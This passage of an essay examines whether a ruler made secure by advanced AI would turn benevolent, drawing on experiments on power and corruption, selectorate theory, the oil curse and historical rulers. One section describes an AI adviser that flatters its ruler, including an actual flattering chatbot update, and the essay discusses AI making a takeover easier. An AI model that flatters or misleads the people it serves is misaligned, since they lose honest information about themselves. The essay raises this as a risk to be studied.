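The stakes in the games were tiny, and a student who spends a dollar on deciding what a stranger earns may just be relieving the boredom of an hour in a laboratory. The games therefore don't show that 41% of people would overthrow a government. Apart from those who hardly ever bought power, Gidseg's students bought more of it when it was cheaper, whether it was power to help or to hurt, and that result probably does carry over. If AI makes a coup possible with fewer supporters, less time and less personal risk, more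 people may be tempted.

### One person among fifty

Even if nearly everybody would be satisfied with comfort and freedom, capture needs only one person who isn't. Suppose *n* people are in a position to seize control, and each has an independent chance *p* of trying. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 50 people each have an independent 2% chance of betraying our trust, the chance that at least one of them will is about 64%, so the group as a whole would not deserve that trust even though any one member probably would.

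The chance that at least one of the 50 people tries depends heavily on whether their decisions are independent. If all 50 would try in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is only 2%. If one person's attempt ruled out all the others, the 50 separate chances would add up to 100%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. Suppose, for example, that half of all possible futures are calm and nobody tries, while in the tense half each person has a 4% chance of trying. Each person's average chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one attempt falls to about 44%.

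Fear could raise the figure instead. The 50 would know about one another, and, as Hobbes would expect, a person with no wish to rule might act because he suspected that somebody else was about to. One ambitious person could therefore lead several cautious ones to plot, so the 2% would depend largely on who else was in the group, and not just on each person's character.

The 50 people would also differ in ambition. If one had a 51% chance of trying and the other 49 had a 1% chance each, the average would still be 2%, but the chance of at least one attempt would rise to 70%. If people act independently, the chance of at least one attempt for a given average is lowest when everyone is equally likely to try, so treating a group with a few very ambitious people as uniform understates the danger. People who reach such positions may also differ from the students and online volunteers in the experiments.

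The chance of an attempt also grows over time. If the 2% covered a single decade and the opportunity stayed open, the chance of at least one attempt within a century would be over 99.9%. It therefore matters a great deal whether the opportunity ever closes, and who sets the terms.

### Separate contests and deterrence

People who want to come first don't all have to compete for the same thing. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Open Thread 415* to readers who worry that a neighbour will always own a moon 20% bigger than theirs. He lists people with different kinds of status, including Jeff Bezos, Malala Yousafzai, Dolly Parton and Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River. Few of them would gain much by beating another at what that person is known for.

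Psychology gives this reply some support. Anderson and colleagues stress that status belongs to a particular group, so someone can have high status at work and low status at home. They cite a university research group where status depended on technical skill and not on income. If people competed in ten contests and success in each was independent of success in the others, about 65% of them would be in the top tenth of at least one. That share would be lower in practice because talents tend to go together, and ranking high in a contest nobody cares about would be little comfort. Still, people with unlimited leisure could invent many contests and care about them intensely.

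Keynes thought that making money gave people a less harmful outlet for the desire to dominate others. In *The General Theory* (1936), he wrote that it was better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens, and that the first was sometimes a substitute for the second. Abundance could remove that outlet if money no longer set people apart. Nobody knows whether sport, art or property elsewhere in the galaxy would replace it.

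Separate contests help much less with a desire for control. Thousands of people can each be champion of a different contest, but only one person can have the final say over an army. Someone who wants to decide what happens to everybody won't accept a chess title instead. He might conceivably accept a simulated empire, if he didn't mind that its subjects weren't real.

He might still be afraid to try. If deterrence cut each person's chance of trying from 2% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of the 50 would try would fall from 64% to about 10%. If nine out of ten attempts then failed, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 1%. Ordinary precautions could therefore greatly reduce the danger from ambition.

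Abundance could make some people easier to deter from seizing power, because someone who expects to live in luxury for centuries has a lot to lose. Deterrence would work best on those who want comfort or security, less well on those who think life without control is hardly worth having, and worst on those who think a rival will destroy them if they wait. It also only works if others can punish a failed attempt, and they may not be able to if AI lets someone hide his preparations until it is too late.

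### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from people who already have everything except control. Researchers could follow founders who have sold their companies and count how many retire, how many start competing at something harmless, and how many look for new ways to direct other people's lives. Comparing those whose fortunes were safe with those who faced lawsuits or political threats would help distinguish Hobbes's explanation from Hirsch's.

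A sharper test would compare rulers who have had a credible offer of immunity and a comfortable retirement with rulers who could expect prison or worse if they stepped down. If fear keeps rulers in office, those with a safe way out should leave much more readily. If they are just as likely to stay, they probably want rank or control itself. Rulers who have done terrible things are less likely to get such an offer or to believe it, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

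Economists could also repeat the power games with generals and chief executives, for sums that mattered to them, and give some participants a large guaranteed income first. If those participants became less willing to pay for control over others, and stayed that way, it would be some evidence for the optimists' view. But the result would describe the typical participant, and the danger comes from rare people whose desire for control persists.

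Researchers would struggle to show that such people are rare enough. To keep the chance of any attempt among 50 independent people below 5%, each person's chance must be no more than about 0.1%. They would have to observe about 3,000 people with the same opportunity, and see no attempts, to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. There have never been 3,000 people who could take over a country with the help of AI, and giving that many people the ability in order to study them would be unwise.

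## Whether secure power makes its holder better or worse

The historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and that "absolute power corrupts absolutely". At least three things could make that true. Bad people may be keener to get power and better at getting it. Holding power may make people worse. Or power may do little harm in itself, but people may do terrible things because they are afraid of losing it.

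Seth Herd's hopes for a secure ruler depend on fear being the main cause of rulers' cruelty. Total security would remove the fear, but it wouldn't improve someone who was cruel before he took over. Power itself may also make people worse, and a secure ruler would have more of it than anyone in history, for as long as he lived.

### Leaders chosen at random

When an official is corrupt, we usually can't tell whether the job changed him or he was like that already. Researchers can separate the two by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did this with 478 business students in Switzerland in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They made 162 of the students leaders and let each one decide how much real money he and his followers would get.

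A leader could leave the default payments alone, give up a little so that his followers got more, or take 50 extra points and reduce his followers' total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to take 150 points and reduce that total by 180. Bendahan and colleagues also varied whether a leader had one follower or three. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader would enrich himself at his followers' expense.

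| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

At the start of a second experiment, fewer than 4% of students said a responsible leader would take the extra money. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. After the fifth decision, 72 of them got two more followers, and after the tenth they also got the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

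People who scored as honest on a personality test took less at the start, but honesty gave them no detectable protection once their power grew. Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone.

Nobody could remove these leaders, punish them or find out who they were, so they had no reason to fear losing power, which makes the result a problem for Herd's argument. But the experiment changed more than the leaders' power. When a leader with one follower took 50 points, that follower lost 60. When a leader with three followers took 50, each follower lost only 20, which may have felt less cruel. The fourth option also tripled the amount a leader could take. Some of what looks like corruption may therefore be a response to smaller individual harms and a bigger temptation.

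Among leaders whose power stayed the same, the estimated chance of taking extra money in all five decisions of a stage was 14% at the start and 15% at the end. Among those who gained power, it rose from 20% to 39%. Over a single session, then, gaining power seems to have made leaders more likely to take extra money, while keeping a little power left their behavior about the same.

Bendahan and colleagues explain the leaders' behaviour with a simple formula. A leader's satisfaction is

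*L* + *l* × *x* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the money he starts with, *x* is how far he exploits his position, and *l* is what he gains from each unit of exploitation. The most exploitation that other people would accept is *n*, and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort he feels for each unit beyond it. They assume that this discomfort shrinks as his power *p* grows. He breaks the norm whenever

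*l* > *c*(*p*)

Herd could accept all of this and still be hopeful. If a ruler already has everything money can buy, *l* is close to zero for money, and even slight discomfort will stop him from taking more. The game can't test this, because its leaders always had something to gain. But *l* needn't be close to zero for things that stay scarce. A ruler who enjoys being obeyed still needs people to obey him, and if the formula is right, his power has weakened the discomfort that might have held him back.

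### Power as an amplifier

Much of the research on power builds on a theory that the psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in 2003. They argued that powerful people live among rewards and have few constraints, so they feel good, notice opportunities and act on their impulses. People without power, they argued, watch for threats and hold back.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pools 813 samples with 269,534 participants and finds good support for this. Power changes behaviour mainly through people's feelings, and it makes powerful people bolder more than it makes powerless people cautious. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), the lead researcher, Tyler Sabey, compares power to caffeine. He found that power goes with more helping and speaking up, but also with more aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. In his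 view, power strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has.

If so, whether a secure ruler behaves well depends on what he was like beforehand. Several smaller studies fit this view. Lamprinakos and four co-authors found in 2024 that power could either increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people already thought about cheating. *Out of Control!?* describes an experiment in which powerful people behaved worse when thinking about their personal selves than when thinking about their social selves. But Bendahan and colleagues expected power to corrupt dishonest leaders more than honest ones, and it didn't, so perhaps power amplifies some traits and overrides others.

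Whether anyone is watching also seems to matter. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no clear overall effect on how much they helped others. But when other people could see them, those made to feel powerful were more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. When nobody could see them, they were less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations, although the margin of error just included zero. Zhu and colleagues also found that power made people more helpful when the request stressed what the helper would get out of it, but not when it stressed the good of others.

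Only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that clearly made the behaviour visible or hidden, so these figures are rough. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*. They showed some of their 140 participants a film meant to arouse a desire for power, then asked everyone to share money with a girl in need. The film's effect depended on whether the experimenter was there to see how much they gave.

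These results suggest that powerful people are often generous because it earns them a good reputation. Elected leaders and billionaires need a good reputation, but a ruler who could decide what everybody saw, or have his AI make everybody admire him, would get one without being generous.

### Findings that did not hold up

Some of the best-known results in this field are shaky. In a 2006 experiment, people who had just recalled a time when they held power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads so that it looked right to them and backwards to everyone else. Psychologists took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view, and Bendahan and colleagues cited the research as one reason power might corrupt.

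FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online replication record, lists one attempt to repeat the research, which failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again with several groups, and only one leaned in the expected direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33.

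A 2009 experiment compared power over others with freedom from other people's influence, and reported that both made people bolder. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) used 295 participants, compared with 113 in the original, and did not find this effect. It partly confirmed a second original finding, that people with power over others relied less on stereotypes than people with freedom from others' influence.

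Many studies of this kind only ask people to remember or imagine having power, which is a weak substitute for having it. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real control over real money, and power had the same effect in both experiments. I trust their result more than the forehead experiment, although all their leaders were young business students in one country. The large pooled analysis doesn't resolve how much to believe these findings, because its average is only as reliable as the studies in it.

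### Secure leaders and threatened ones

The most direct evidence on Herd's claim comes from experiments that vary whether a leader can lose his position. Maner and Mead (2010) ran five such experiments, reported in *The essential tension between leadership and power*. They told some leaders that the group's roles might change during the session and others that their place was safe. Other participants worked in groups of equals. In two of the experiments, the leaders also learned that one member of their group was unusually good at the task.

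*Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes experiments in which most leaders did what was best for the group. The exceptions were leaders who liked having authority over others and might lose it. They had a talented member keep time while less capable people built the puzzle. When they had to send somebody away, they dismissed the skilled member rather than the inept one. They also withheld clues that would have helped the group.

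In later experiments, such leaders kept talented subordinates from talking to or befriending other group members. In one, they placed a skilled subordinate's chair about 5 inches from their own, compared with 25 inches in groups of equals. Leaders who mainly wanted respect did none of this. In the experiments that included secure leaders, even those who loved authority stopped behaving this way once their position was safe. Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power does, which is very close to Herd's view.

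Studies of real managers had similar results. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, asked 159 Dutch supervisors how much they feared that subordinates would undermine them, and asked a subordinate of each how selfishly the supervisor behaved. The more fearful supervisors were rated more selfish, with a correlation of 0.28. In a study of 56 teams, the correlation was 0.41. The University of Groningen's *The fear of losing power deters leaders from delegating* reports related research by Sanne Feenstra, who found that leaders in unstable positions distrust their employees and give them less responsibility.

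Causation could also run the other way, since a boss who takes credit for other people's work has good reason to worry about a revolt. To test for cause and effect, Wisse and colleagues asked 387 American supervisors to imagine that their position was either safe or under threat. Those who imagined a threat said they would act more selfishly, averaging 2.75 compared with 2.34 for those who imagined being safe. The difference was clear only among those who imagined a very competitive company. But in the threatening version, the employees were also slacking off and sabotaging their boss, so some supervisors may have been imagining revenge.

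The experiments support part of Herd's claim. A secure leader has no reason to hold back talented people, and Maner's secure leaders didn't. But they also had nothing to gain from hurting their group. Bendahan's leaders were just as secure but could gain by hurting their followers, and they often hurt them. Security seems to remove one motive for treating people badly but not the others.

Maner's secure leaders also answered to an experimenter, who had told them to help the group do well, so their security was very different from that of a ruler with no superior. Competition with a rival group can sometimes improve leaders, but a ruler of the whole world would have no rival group. Maner and Mead found that the selfish behaviour disappeared under such competition, even among leaders who might lose their position.

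### Who reaches the top

All these experimenters chose their leaders by lottery, but countries don't choose their rulers that way. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) argue that the link between power and dishonesty may come mainly from who gets power. They measured dominance, a tendency to get one's way by being forceful. In their first study, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and won raffle tickets according to the total they reported. More dominant students reported higher totals (the correlation was 0.26), so they were probably lying more.

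In the next study, 179 employees threw a virtual die that the researchers had fixed to give a total of 12. They needed 14 to qualify for a well-paid follow-up task, and 35% claimed to have reached it. People with power at work lied more often. Once Kim and Guinote took dominance into account, this link was no longer statistically significant. But its estimated size had fallen by only about a sixth, so power may still have had an effect that the study was too small to confirm. In later experiments, Kim and Guinote assigned power at random and found that it had inconsistent effects on honesty.

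This is a problem for Herd because dominant people cheated when they reported their dice rolls, even though nobody's position was at stake. Security might stop such a person from persecuting his rivals, but little here suggests that it would make him honest.

Dominant people are also more common in positions of power. Kim and Guinote cite research on the British civil service, where managers were more dominant than the general public and senior managers more dominant still. In their own sample of employees, people with power scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher on dominance than people without it. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 2% of people with power would be as dominant as the most dominant 1% of people without it.

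A modest advantage like that can add up. Suppose 1% of people have some dangerous trait, and that it doubles their odds of winning each of five contests on the way to supreme power. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double five times, so the trait's share among the final winners is

32 / (32 + 99) ≈ 24%

The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows why a trait that is rare in the population needn't be rare among rulers. People may still reject a candidate whose cruelty becomes obvious.

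A person can be dominant without being cruel. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann focus on people who combine psychopathy, narcissism, manipulativeness and sadism. They argue that such people want power more than most and are better placed to get it, because they can be charming and are willing to lie or kill. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had many of these traits. Advanced AI could make such a person's rule permanent, so Althaus and Baumann recommend developing tests for malevolence that people can't fake and using them to screen candidates for powerful positions.

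There are few good figures on how common these traits are among heads of government. Rulers rarely agree to psychological tests, and a manipulative person can easily give reassuring answers on a questionnaire. Biographers who judge dictators afterwards already know about the atrocities, so they may be tempted to read malevolence into everything else. The argument that selection favours such people is plausible, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it makes the risk of a terrible ruler 2% or 20%.

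### An adviser who tells the ruler what he wants to hear

Participants in these experiments held power for an hour or two over a few people and modest sums of money. No leader has ever had complete security, centuries to live and an honest adviser far more intelligent than any human. The experiments can show that fear makes some leaders worse, but not that a long life without fear makes anyone better. Herd's argument that such a leader would improve depends heavily on the adviser staying honest.

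Unlike the officials who misled past autocrats, an AI would have no career to protect, and it could check the harvest figures itself. But developers often train AI partly on whether people like its answers, which can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT. The company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, which unintentionally made the chatbot absurdly flattering.

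Herd accepts that current AI is very sycophantic, but he expects the problem to shrink. He thinks an AI that can invent new technology and plan brilliantly has to be good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so it could hardly flatter anyone by accident. That is a good reason to expect the AI to know the truth but a much weaker reason to expect it to tell the truth, because it could understand exactly how bad things are and still praise the person in power.

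Herd also assumes that a ruler would have to ask for flattery, but a ruler could end up with a flatterer without asking for one. Suppose he gets a new version of his adviser every year and picks the candidate he most enjoys talking to. He may believe that he is choosing the wisest one. After twenty years, he could have an adviser that never upsets him, without having made any decision he would recognise as choosing to be deceived.

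The ruler's isolation would probably differ from that of past autocrats. He wants his factories to work and his weapons to hit their targets, so he would notice if his AI lied about those. He has no such check on what it tells him about his own character. He might therefore know exactly how much food his subjects had and still believe, wrongly, that they loved him and that his critics were fools. Herd's hope that the ruler will become a better person depends on honest criticism of his character, the subject on which flattery would be hardest to detect.

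For honest criticism to have any effect, a ruler also has to listen to it. Bendahan and colleagues cite research in which powerful people tended to ignore advice. A ruler whose adviser always told him the truth could stop asking it about anything important.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

One experiment could combine the designs of the two studies whose results now seem to conflict. Researchers would give leaders different amounts of power, make some of them impossible to remove, and vary how much they could gain by hurting their followers, down to nothing. Each follower's loss would have to stay the same throughout, which would fix the main weakness in the Swiss study. Herd should expect almost all secure leaders to be kind when they gain nothing by doing harm. If several per cent still did harm for no reward, his guess that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards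 most others would look too low. The Arizona students who paid only to lower their partners' earnings may be a sign that it is.

Researchers could gather evidence over longer periods from real companies, where some founders hold special shares that make them almost impossible to dismiss. They could track how employees rated these founders before and after the founders got the shares, and compare the changes with those for founders who narrowly failed to get them. If Herd is right, the secure founders should gradually become more generous and more willing to promote talented people who might outshine them. If power itself corrupts, their ratings should get worse even though they have less to fear.

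The question about flattery would be the easiest to test, because the technology already exists. Researchers could give several hundred managers an AI adviser for a year, half of them a blunt one and half an agreeable one, and ask their staff how the managers changed. They could then let the managers adjust the adviser's manner. If most managers kept the blunt one and treated people better, Herd's ruler would seem more believable. If they made it a little more agreeable each month, Herd would need to explain why a ruler with no boss and no rivals would choose differently.

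## How rulers have treated people whose work they did not need

Experiments cannot give people great power for decades, but many people in history have held it, and some stopped needing the work of those beneath them. During the Napoleonic Wars, landlords in the west of Scotland made large profits from kelp, a seaweed that their tenants gathered and burned to make ash for soap and glass. To keep their tenants, the landlords lobbied for an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the wars, the price of kelp collapsed. Sheep were now more profitable than tenants and needed only a few shepherds, so many landlords evicted people or paid to ship them abroad.

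Rulers did not all treat such people alike. When the potato crop failed in the 1840s, Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan ruined himself feeding local people and had to take a clerk's job in London. John Gordon of Cluny, one of the richest commoners in Scotland, shipped well over a thousand islanders to Canada in 1851, some of them by force. Seth Herd could fairly say that MacLeod's kindness would have cost him nothing in a world of plenty. Gordon is a harder case for Herd because he could already afford to help the islanders.

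### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain whom rulers look after. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues outlined it in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), and Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed it fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of a say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope.

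Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend in a country of ten million people. If he spends it on public goods, such as roads, clinics and honest courts, each resident gets a benefit worth $500. If he divides the budget *B* among *W* essential supporters instead, each gets *B*/*W*. His supporters prefer the cash whenever

*B* / *W* > $500

If a ruler has $1 billion, he can divide it among his supporters or spend it on clinics worth $500 to each of them. With 100 supporters, each would get $10 million, so they would prefer the money. They would prefer the clinics if there were five million of them, because each would get only $200. A ruler who needs more than two million supporters will therefore do better with public goods, even if he cares about nobody.

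A ruler with few supporters can also buy their loyalty cheaply, because anyone who helps a rival into power may then be discarded. In *Applications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides, the chance of a place in a future coalition is *W*/*S*, where *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* is the size of the selectorate it is drawn from. If the ruler's 100 supporters come from a selectorate of one million, that chance is one in 10,000. A rival's offer of $10 million a year is then worth only $1,000 a year on average, leaving aside anything he pays up front. The ruler can keep all 100 supporters for little more than $100,000 a year and do what he likes with the rest of the billion.

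As the number of supporters a ruler needs approaches zero, so does the amount he has to spend on them. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, points out that the ruler can spend the leftover money on good works instead of stealing it. He gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples of public-spirited autocrats, but he thinks such rulers are rare and that most of them have bad ideas about how to help, as Mao did with the Great Leap Forward.

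The theory explains what rulers must do to stay in power, so it is of very little use for predicting what a ruler would do if he needed no supporters and nobody could remove him. He could spend the money however he wished. Past autocrats' looting is an imperfect guide to what he would wish, because some of them were saving money to fight off challengers, and a secure ruler wouldn't have to.

The evidence is disputed even for ordinary rulers. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised the theory's statistical tests in 2008. In a reply that appears on ScienceGate, the theory's proponents accepted a criticism of how they had handled control variables, but maintained that the size of the winning coalition predicts how much a government provides for everyone.

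### Leopold's two countries

Leopold II of Belgium, cousin_it's main example in his debate with Herd, is also one of Bueno de Mesquita's best cases, because he ruled two countries at once under very different constraints. In Belgium, he had to work with an elected parliament. Workers gained the right to strike during his reign, and he supported public works and an 1889 law that banned employing children under twelve. The Congo was his personal property from 1885 to 1908. The soldiers of his private army there, the Force Publique, earned low wages plus commission on the rubber they extracted, and they cut off hands to prove how many supposed rebels they had killed. As many as ten million people may have died, though estimates vary widely.

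Votes alone can't explain why Belgians did better. Bueno de Mesquita reports that at first only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians, about 2%, could vote. Most of the workers who gained from the reforms had no vote, but they could strike and riot. Deadly riots in 1886 came before the child labour law, and a general strike in 1893 helped win the vote for all men. Belgian workers had leverage because employers needed them and had limited means of forcing them to work. Leopold needed Congolese workers just as much, but he could force them to work.

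Racism is another obvious explanation. To test it, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, stole on a huge scale and tortured his opponents, so racism isn't necessary for that kind of rule. Racism may still have made Leopold's rule worse. Bueno de Mesquita attributes millions of deaths to Leopold and hundreds of thousands to Mobutu.

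The gap may also reflect how Leopold and Mobutu got their money. Leopold needed huge numbers of people to collect rubber, while Mobutu could live on copper and foreign aid. If that is the reason, powerless people were in more danger from a ruler who needed their work than from one who didn't. Herd is right that a ruler with robots would have no reason to copy Leopold. Such a ruler would have more in common with Mobutu, who left most of his subjects poor and had plenty of money that didn't depend on them.

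### States that live on oil

Many governments have been in Mobutu's position, which is why Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 10, a country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points over five years. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops didn't. Farming employs far more people than drilling or mining, so this is some evidence that people get more say when the government's income depends on their work.

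Ross also found support for two explanations. Governments that collected less of their revenue from personal and business taxes were less democratic, perhaps because people who pay little tax demand less in return. Oil states also spent more on their armies, which can put down protests.

He acknowledged in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for fixed differences between countries. Oil states may therefore have been less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in 2011. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil or minerals made them less democratic.

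Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the effect appeared around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. This fits Ross's explanation well, since oil could hardly make rulers less dependent on taxes while foreign companies took most of the profit.

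The effect also seems to work in reverse. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries were becoming more democratic in those years anyway, but after fifteen years these countries' democracy scores had risen about 9 percentage points more than the general trend among oil producers would predict. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy became more common.

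Other researchers think the curse is much narrower. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped democracy elsewhere. Venezuela, for example, arguably paid for decades of democracy with oil. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, examined Guyana, which discovered enormous oil deposits in 2015. Its government lost an election in 2020 and refused to leave office for five months, but Swenson and Schmoll blame ethnic parties and winner-take-all elections, which had caused similar trouble long before the discovery.

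Researchers agree more about how oil affects rulers who are already authoritarian. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports no consensus on whether a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. A review by Ross (2015) also concludes that it does. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak.

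If income from AI worked like income from oil, it would help dictators stay in power but might do little harm to a strong democracy. But even the richest oil states need people to teach, build and fight.

### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Kuwait

Norway had free elections and independent courts long before it found oil in 1969, and Ross sees no discernible harm to democracy there. Its experience shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay high taxes, so it isn't evidence that those institutions could survive if the country no longer needed its citizens.

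Equatorial Guinea's oil went to a dictator, Teodoro Obiang, who had been in power since a 1979 coup when production took off in the mid-1990s. Within about fifteen years, average income was among the highest in Africa, yet a 2006 household survey found roughly three-quarters of the population living in poverty. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of embezzling public money that he had spent on a Paris mansion and luxury cars.

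Obiang could have given everybody decent schools and clinics and still been extremely rich. This counts against the hope that rulers will be generous once they can easily afford it. Herd could answer that generosity still cost Obiang too much, because he had to keep relatives and generals loyal and had good reason to fear a coup, having led one himself.

Kuwait's ruling family has been far more generous to its citizens. Citizens pay no income tax, get free schooling and health care, and mostly work for the government, often in jobs the country could do without. About two-thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, who do most of the work in private firms and homes. Their right to stay usually depends on an employer, and a worker who leaves that employer without permission risks arrest and deportation.

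The citizens live better than the migrants, even though the migrants are more useful, because the government can deport migrants and easily replace them, while citizens have relatives in the ministries and the army and have usually had an elected parliament. Citizens are also few enough for oil to support them in comfort. So people may live well without doing necessary work, as long as they belong to a group the ruler has to keep happy or feels loyal to.

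But a ruler may be able to change who counts as a citizen. Kuwait has long refused citizenship to around 100,000 stateless residents, known as the Bidoon. In 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and the government then stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

Gulf rulers are not secure in Herd's sense either. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised his people about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits. He may have cared about them, but the timing suggests he also feared they would revolt.

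### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites shared power for the same reason. When poor people threatened to revolt, the rich could offer them money, but the poor had reason to doubt that the payments would continue after the threat passed. Giving them the vote made the promise believable because they could then tax the rich themselves. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for example, followed serious riots and fear of revolution.

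In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if workers are always organised enough to revolt, the rich can keep paying them without giving them the vote, since everyone knows the workers would revolt if the payments stopped. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

A simplified version of their reasoning shows what happens as revolt becomes hopeless. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability *q*, destroys a fraction *m* of the economy, and leaves the rest to the rebels. If it fails, they get nothing. To make revolt unattractive, the elite has to leave people at least a share of output equal to

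*q* × (1 − *m*)

If a revolt has an even chance of success and would destroy 30% of the economy, the elite has to leave people a 35% share of the economy to prevent it. If the chance of success falls to 1%, the share falls to 0.7%. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, even 0.7% would be seven times what the world produces now. But against an army of loyal robots, a revolt might have no chance of success, and then the elite wouldn't have to leave people anything.

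Elites have had other reasons to share power. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that some of the British elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to compete by offering public services instead of favours to a few. Other economists link the extension of the vote to war, since governments often extended it when they needed more soldiers and taxes. Machines could remove the military reason for sharing power. An elite could still want better government, but only if its members still depended on politicians.

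Women's suffrage fits badly with the theory that elites extend the vote to prevent revolt. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after huge petitions, when nobody expected them to overthrow the state. Established democracies have also gone for decades without a serious threat of revolution, and their elites haven't taken the vote back. Belief in equal rights probably helps to explain this. Another reason is that anyone who tried would need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

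### Native Americans, Russian serfs and famine in India

Native Americans are the closest match in the debate to people whose work a government didn't need. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how Europeans around the Great Lakes accommodated Native peoples for generations because they needed them as allies and trading partners. That ended after the War of 1812, when the United States no longer had a European rival there. Cherokee soldiers helped Andrew Jackson win an important battle in 1814. As president, he signed the 1830 law that led to the removal of the Cherokee, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died as a result.

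Both debaters can cite this case. cousin_it is right that people who were no longer useful lost their protection. Herd is also right that the United States wanted their land, so it wasn't indifferent to them the way a ruler with whole planets to spare might be. But even a very rich ruler might want a particular stretch of coast where other people live.

Herd's example, Russian serfdom, is a weaker test because nobles depended on their serfs' work, but it supports his view that greed causes a lot of cruelty. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in 2018 that abolition in 1861 raised farm output and left peasants better fed, so serfdom had been making the country poorer while it kept the nobles rich. Fear helped end serfdom. Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below.

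Serfdom also shows how unaccountable power lets the occasional sadist act freely. The noblewoman Darya Saltykova tortured serfs to death while officials ignored years of complaints. A court convicted her in 1768 of killing 38 people. She gained nothing from the killings, which destroyed her own property. But under serfdom, such a person could hurt only the people on her own estates.

cousin_it uses India to argue for spreading power out. He says famines killed many millions under British rule, stopped instantly at independence and never returned. The contrast is real but not that clean. Famines in the late nineteenth century did kill many millions, but India then went about four decades without another on that scale, partly because officials had adopted rules for famine relief. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed around three million people, four years before independence.

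Famine did return to India after independence, but on a much smaller scale. Bihar's state government declared one in 1967. During a severe drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, perhaps 130,000 more people died than usual, although a large public works programme probably saved many lives. American wheat, railways and better harvests also helped India avoid worse famines.

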